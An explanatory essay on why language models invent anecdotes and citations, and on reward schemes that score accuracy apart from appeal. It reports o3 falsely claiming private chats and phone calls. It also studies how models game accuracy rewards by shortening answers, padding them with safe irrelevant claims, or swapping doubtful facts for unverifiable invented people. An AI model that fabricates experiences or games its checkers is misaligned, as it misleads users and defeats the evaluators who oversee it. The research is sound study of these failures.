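Models could invent people even if raters never rewarded it. Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of patients, neighbours and personal experiences, so a model that imitates a human adviser may invent a neighbour. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi collected complaints about OpenAI's o3 model that fit this explanation. One user asked for the sources behind a claim about scholarships, and o3's list included private chats and in-person question sessions. Another user wanted somewhere to eat oatmeal, and o3 claimed to have made several phone calls within eight seconds. A human adviser could truthfully have made claims like these, but they make an answer look better researched, so training on approval could have encouraged them.

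There is also a statistical reason to expect invention. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For facts that a model can't work out from a general pattern, the expected rate of invention depends on how many appear only once in the training text. Anecdotes about private people are often facts of this kind. A model that has read thousands of stories about coffee and sleep may learn what such stories sound like without remembering who was in them.

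Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of AI models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will therefore encourage confident guesses. This explains invented dates and references better than it explains the anecdote about Dana, because few tests award points for anecdotes.

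Prompts can also demand details that the model doesn't have. For *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, researchers asked ChatGPT to write a personal statement for a medical student applying to train in plastic surgery. The prompt asked for "specific and compelling stories", but its opening gave little more than the student's country, stage of study and chosen programme. For Renze's gift book, the models similarly received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her archive, so they had almost nothing true to write about. Missing information explains only part of the invention, however. When Renze later gave newer models excerpts from the archive, 83.3 per cent of the entries she tested still lacked a confirmed scene, compared with 100 per cent without the excerpts.

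In the best test of prompting, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models and searched for them in three scholarly databases. The share that appeared to be invented ranged from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models invented more when the prompt asked for recent works than when it asked for classic ones, perhaps because recent works appear less often in training text. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers included any.

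Naser concludes that prompts cause models to invent references. This is convincing for formal references, but the search of unprompted answers counted only text with at least two features of a citation, such as an author and year, a journal name or a page number. It would have missed made-up patients and vague mentions of "a Harvard study". Both fit easily into an ordinary answer, whereas few people expect a full reference unless they ask for one.

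## Rewarding accuracy separately from appeal

A vote for an answer doesn't show whether the rater liked its facts or its story. Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding accuracy separately. If models invent things because votes mix accuracy with appeal, they should then invent less. A drop in invention wouldn't fully confirm that mixed votes were the cause, though, because models also invent things for reasons unrelated to raters, and rewarding accuracy should reduce those errors too.

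### Separate reward models

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to reward accuracy separately in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They built QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset of about 5,300 ambiguous factual questions with passages to answer them from. A small model wrote the answers, and workers marked three kinds of problem in them: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; sentences with incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information.

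Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. The relevance model scored each part of a sentence, the factuality model scored each sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer. The total reward was a weighted sum of these scores, minus the usual penalty for drift, so a developer can choose how much accuracy counts by setting the weights.

In one illustration, a model wrongly answers that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature there. The factuality reward is −0.5 for the first sentence and +0.5 for the second. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't identify the wrong sentence.

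Models trained this way made fewer errors of all three kinds than models trained on preference votes from the same group of workers. But the method also gave more precise feedback, which may explain some of the improvement. A separate experiment dealt with only one kind of problem, toxic language. Scoring each sentence instead of the whole text lowered toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1.

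Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward models for QA-FEEDBACK did not train the best language models. However, they measured factuality with another reward model that was right only 77.8 per cent of the time. Both studies trained T5 models, which are now very old. Later researchers mostly replaced the learned factuality reward with checks against sources.

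### Checking an answer claim by claim

Many of the newer rewards use a checker described by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) in *VERISCORE*. A language model lists the checkable claims in an answer. The system searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average answer of 14 sentences contains 23 claims and takes about 100 seconds to check.

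In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) made this take less than five seconds and used it to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. First, they had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most accurate one. Next, they added DPO, using pairs of answers that differed in precision but had similar lengths. Finally, they replaced DPO with online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers and the above-average ones become more likely. The online reward also included a small bonus for relevance.

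| Training | Unsupported claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 23.5 | |
| Imitation | 44.1% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 32.2% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then online training | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

These are averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging which answer was better. DPO reduced unsupported claims almost as much as online training did, but GPT-4o judged the resulting answers much less helpful.

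*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer gets one point if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise. This reward cut the share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, dropped slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. A reward based on VeriScore reduced the share of incorrect claims to 40.6 per cent, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2.

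Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained the same model on an AI judge's rating of overall quality. The share of incorrect claims rose to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error barely changed the judge's rating. This comparison comes closest to testing the diagnosis, and the result fits it, since the model became much more accurate when rewarded for accuracy but less accurate when rewarded for overall quality. But that rise in errors was small, and the judge was an AI model.

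### Saying less, or saying only what is safe

An answer with a single claim, if it is correct, has the same precision as an answer with 50 claims, all correct. A model can therefore earn a high accuracy reward by saying very little. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using an accuracy reward that gave one point to an answer with no unsupported sentences and zero to any other.

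To reward useful detail as well, they had two AI models list the key points that a good answer to each question should cover. Covering all the required points earned 0.8, and optional points could then add up to 0.2. A combined reward gave half its weight to accuracy, 0.4 to key points and 0.1 to whether an AI judge preferred the answer to one from the original model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

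| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Key-point score | Factual sentences per answer | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Accuracy only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The accuracy reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the user needed. It also roughly halved the model's win rate in creative writing against a fixed rival, so a strict accuracy reward can make a model worse at writing the stories users ask for. The combined reward avoided both losses but lost most of the accuracy gain.

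A model can also pad an answer with safe claims. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model answered a question about Leon Wildes by calling him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts:

reward = supported / (total + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported) + μ × win

Here "supported" and "total" count claims, and "win" is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control the bonuses for detail and relevance. Even the first part slightly favours detail, because an answer with one claim scores 0.50 if that claim is supported, while an answer with 20 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95.

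With the first part alone, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5 per cent of the time. Adding a small bonus for detail raised supported claims per answer from 30.0 to 38.3 but lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent, because many of the extra claims were general statements with little relevance. Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance bonus raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent.

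The remedy for gaming therefore reintroduces some reward for appeal. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this too, by combining a factual checklist with a preference reward model for readability and a penalty for length. A small weight on appeal may be harmless if the accuracy reward catches every invented claim, but it matters more if the accuracy reward misses some.

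The gains in accuracy may also be less reliable than the original studies suggest. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods and compared the results on the same tests. Overall, they found no substantial improvement over the original model. One method had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers had become so short that they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims.

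Precision on biographies fell from 35.1 to 34.2 per cent with the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 per cent of the biographies, though the other methods that produced long answers did no better. Amatya and colleagues may have trained the model too little, because they used about a tenth of the method's original training and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They did not test the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues.

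### An invented patient under three scoring rules

None of these studies reports whether training reduced invented anecdotes. That probably depends on how the checker scores a story that nobody can verify. Suppose a model answers the question about afternoon coffee like this:

"Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. About half of it is usually still in the body five hours later. Smoking speeds up its removal, and pregnancy slows it down. Dana, a nurse in Leeds, gave up afternoon coffee and was sleeping through the night within a week."

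The answer contains four checkable facts, all correct, and one invented patient. Let its score be the number of claims that pass divided by the number that count. A checker could treat Dana as false, so that she counts and fails. It could treat her as neutral, so that she counts and passes unless a source contradicts her. Or it could leave her unscored. The last two columns show what happens if the answer gets the fact about smoking wrong:

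| Treatment of Dana | Four correct facts, without Dana | Four correct facts, with Dana | One fact wrong, without Dana | One fact wrong, with Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Unscored | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

**Treating Dana as false** would teach the model to leave her out. Wu and colleagues' workers followed a similar rule, marking incorrect and unverifiable facts as the same kind of error. But the rule would discourage true stories that aren't online. Song and colleagues object that older checkers penalise models unfairly by extracting every statement to check, including personal experiences such as "My grandpa assembled a TV."

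The penalty also shrinks as answers get longer. With 20 correct facts, adding Dana would lower the score only from 1.00 to 0.95. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Wang, Yang and colleagues, an answer of any length could lose the whole point for including her. When the model has a source document, their judge must label a factual sentence unsupported if no clear excerpt supports it.

**Treating her as neutral** can reward an invented story. If one claim in four is wrong, adding Dana raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80, because the error is then one claim in five. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of claims that no source contradicted, and the model raised its score by making correct but less relevant statements. They don't report whether it also told stories. Under their all-or-nothing reward, adding claims can't make up for an error, because a single contradiction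 reduces the score to zero. But Dana would probably still pass, because no source is likely to contradict her.

VeriScore is designed to leave stories, personal experiences and hypotheticals unscored. Its instructions include the example of a post about a family row over wedding cake samples, for which the correct output is that there is no verifiable claim. *FactBench* (2024) also sorts an answer's content by type and checks only the parts labelled as facts or claims.

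This rule is fair to honest storytelling, but it gives the model no reason to leave Dana out, so any bonus for appeal would decide whether she stays. If she makes an AI judge prefer the answer, the relevance bonus used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would add 0.1 points. Even a gap that small can make stories much more common if the penalty for drift is weak. The judge may not consider whether Dana exists. Wang, Yang and colleagues, for example, told theirs not to focus on factuality.

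A model could also improve its measured accuracy by replacing doubtful facts with stories. If it replaced the wrong fact about smoking with the story of Dana, an invented person, its score would rise from 0.75 to 1.00.

A checker may not apply its rule consistently. The description of Dana includes a name, a job and a city, so VeriScore might extract it as a factual claim. VeriScore did extract a claim that unnamed archaeologists found Roman weapons near the Colosseum one summer afternoon, even though it was too vague to verify. Because VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, if it extracted the claim about Dana, it would count it the same as a contradicted one.

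Most unsupported claims are not known to be false. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found support for 55 per cent and a contradiction for only 2.8 per cent. The other 42 per cent were inconclusive. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A reward based on VeriScore will therefore penalise some true statements as well as invented ones.

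A better rule might depend on how the answer presents the case. A labelled hypothetical would go unscored, a real case would need a source, and an unsourced person presented as real would count as unsupported. This would discourage unsourced cases like Dana's but still allow hypotheticals such as "imagine a nurse". It would also penalise some true stories, but a chatbot that can't cite a source for a patient's story probably shouldn't present it as evidence.

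### AI raters in place of people

Replacing human raters with AI models doesn't separate accuracy from appeal if the AI rater still gives one overall vote. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers slightly more than people did. Findeis and colleagues found that it also had stronger preferences than people for structured formatting (0.29, against 0.22 to 0.26) and formal language (0.17, against 0.10 to 0.13). They suggest that AI raters may follow simpler rules of thumb. An AI rater that prefers formal language might mark down a chatty anecdote, but it could still favour one for its length. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may have different preferences.

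AI models seem more useful when they check facts instead of voting. GPT-5, for example, found most of the confirmed errors in medical answers, while individual human raters missed most of them. Human checking is also expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for careful human checking. At that price, an answer with 23 claims would cost more than $170 to check, and online training needs scores for thousands of answers.

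Niwa and colleagues tested six AI models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so AI checkers may be weakest where errors matter most. The four open models also did worse when they saw the question and full answer along with the claim. The extra text may just have distracted them, but the result is still a reason to check each claim apart from any story around it.

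Even the human annotators, who had web pages from vetted sources, found too little evidence to settle 29.2 per cent of the claims and judged another 9.1 per cent impossible to evaluate. A more capable AI checker might settle some of these, but probably not the story about Dana.
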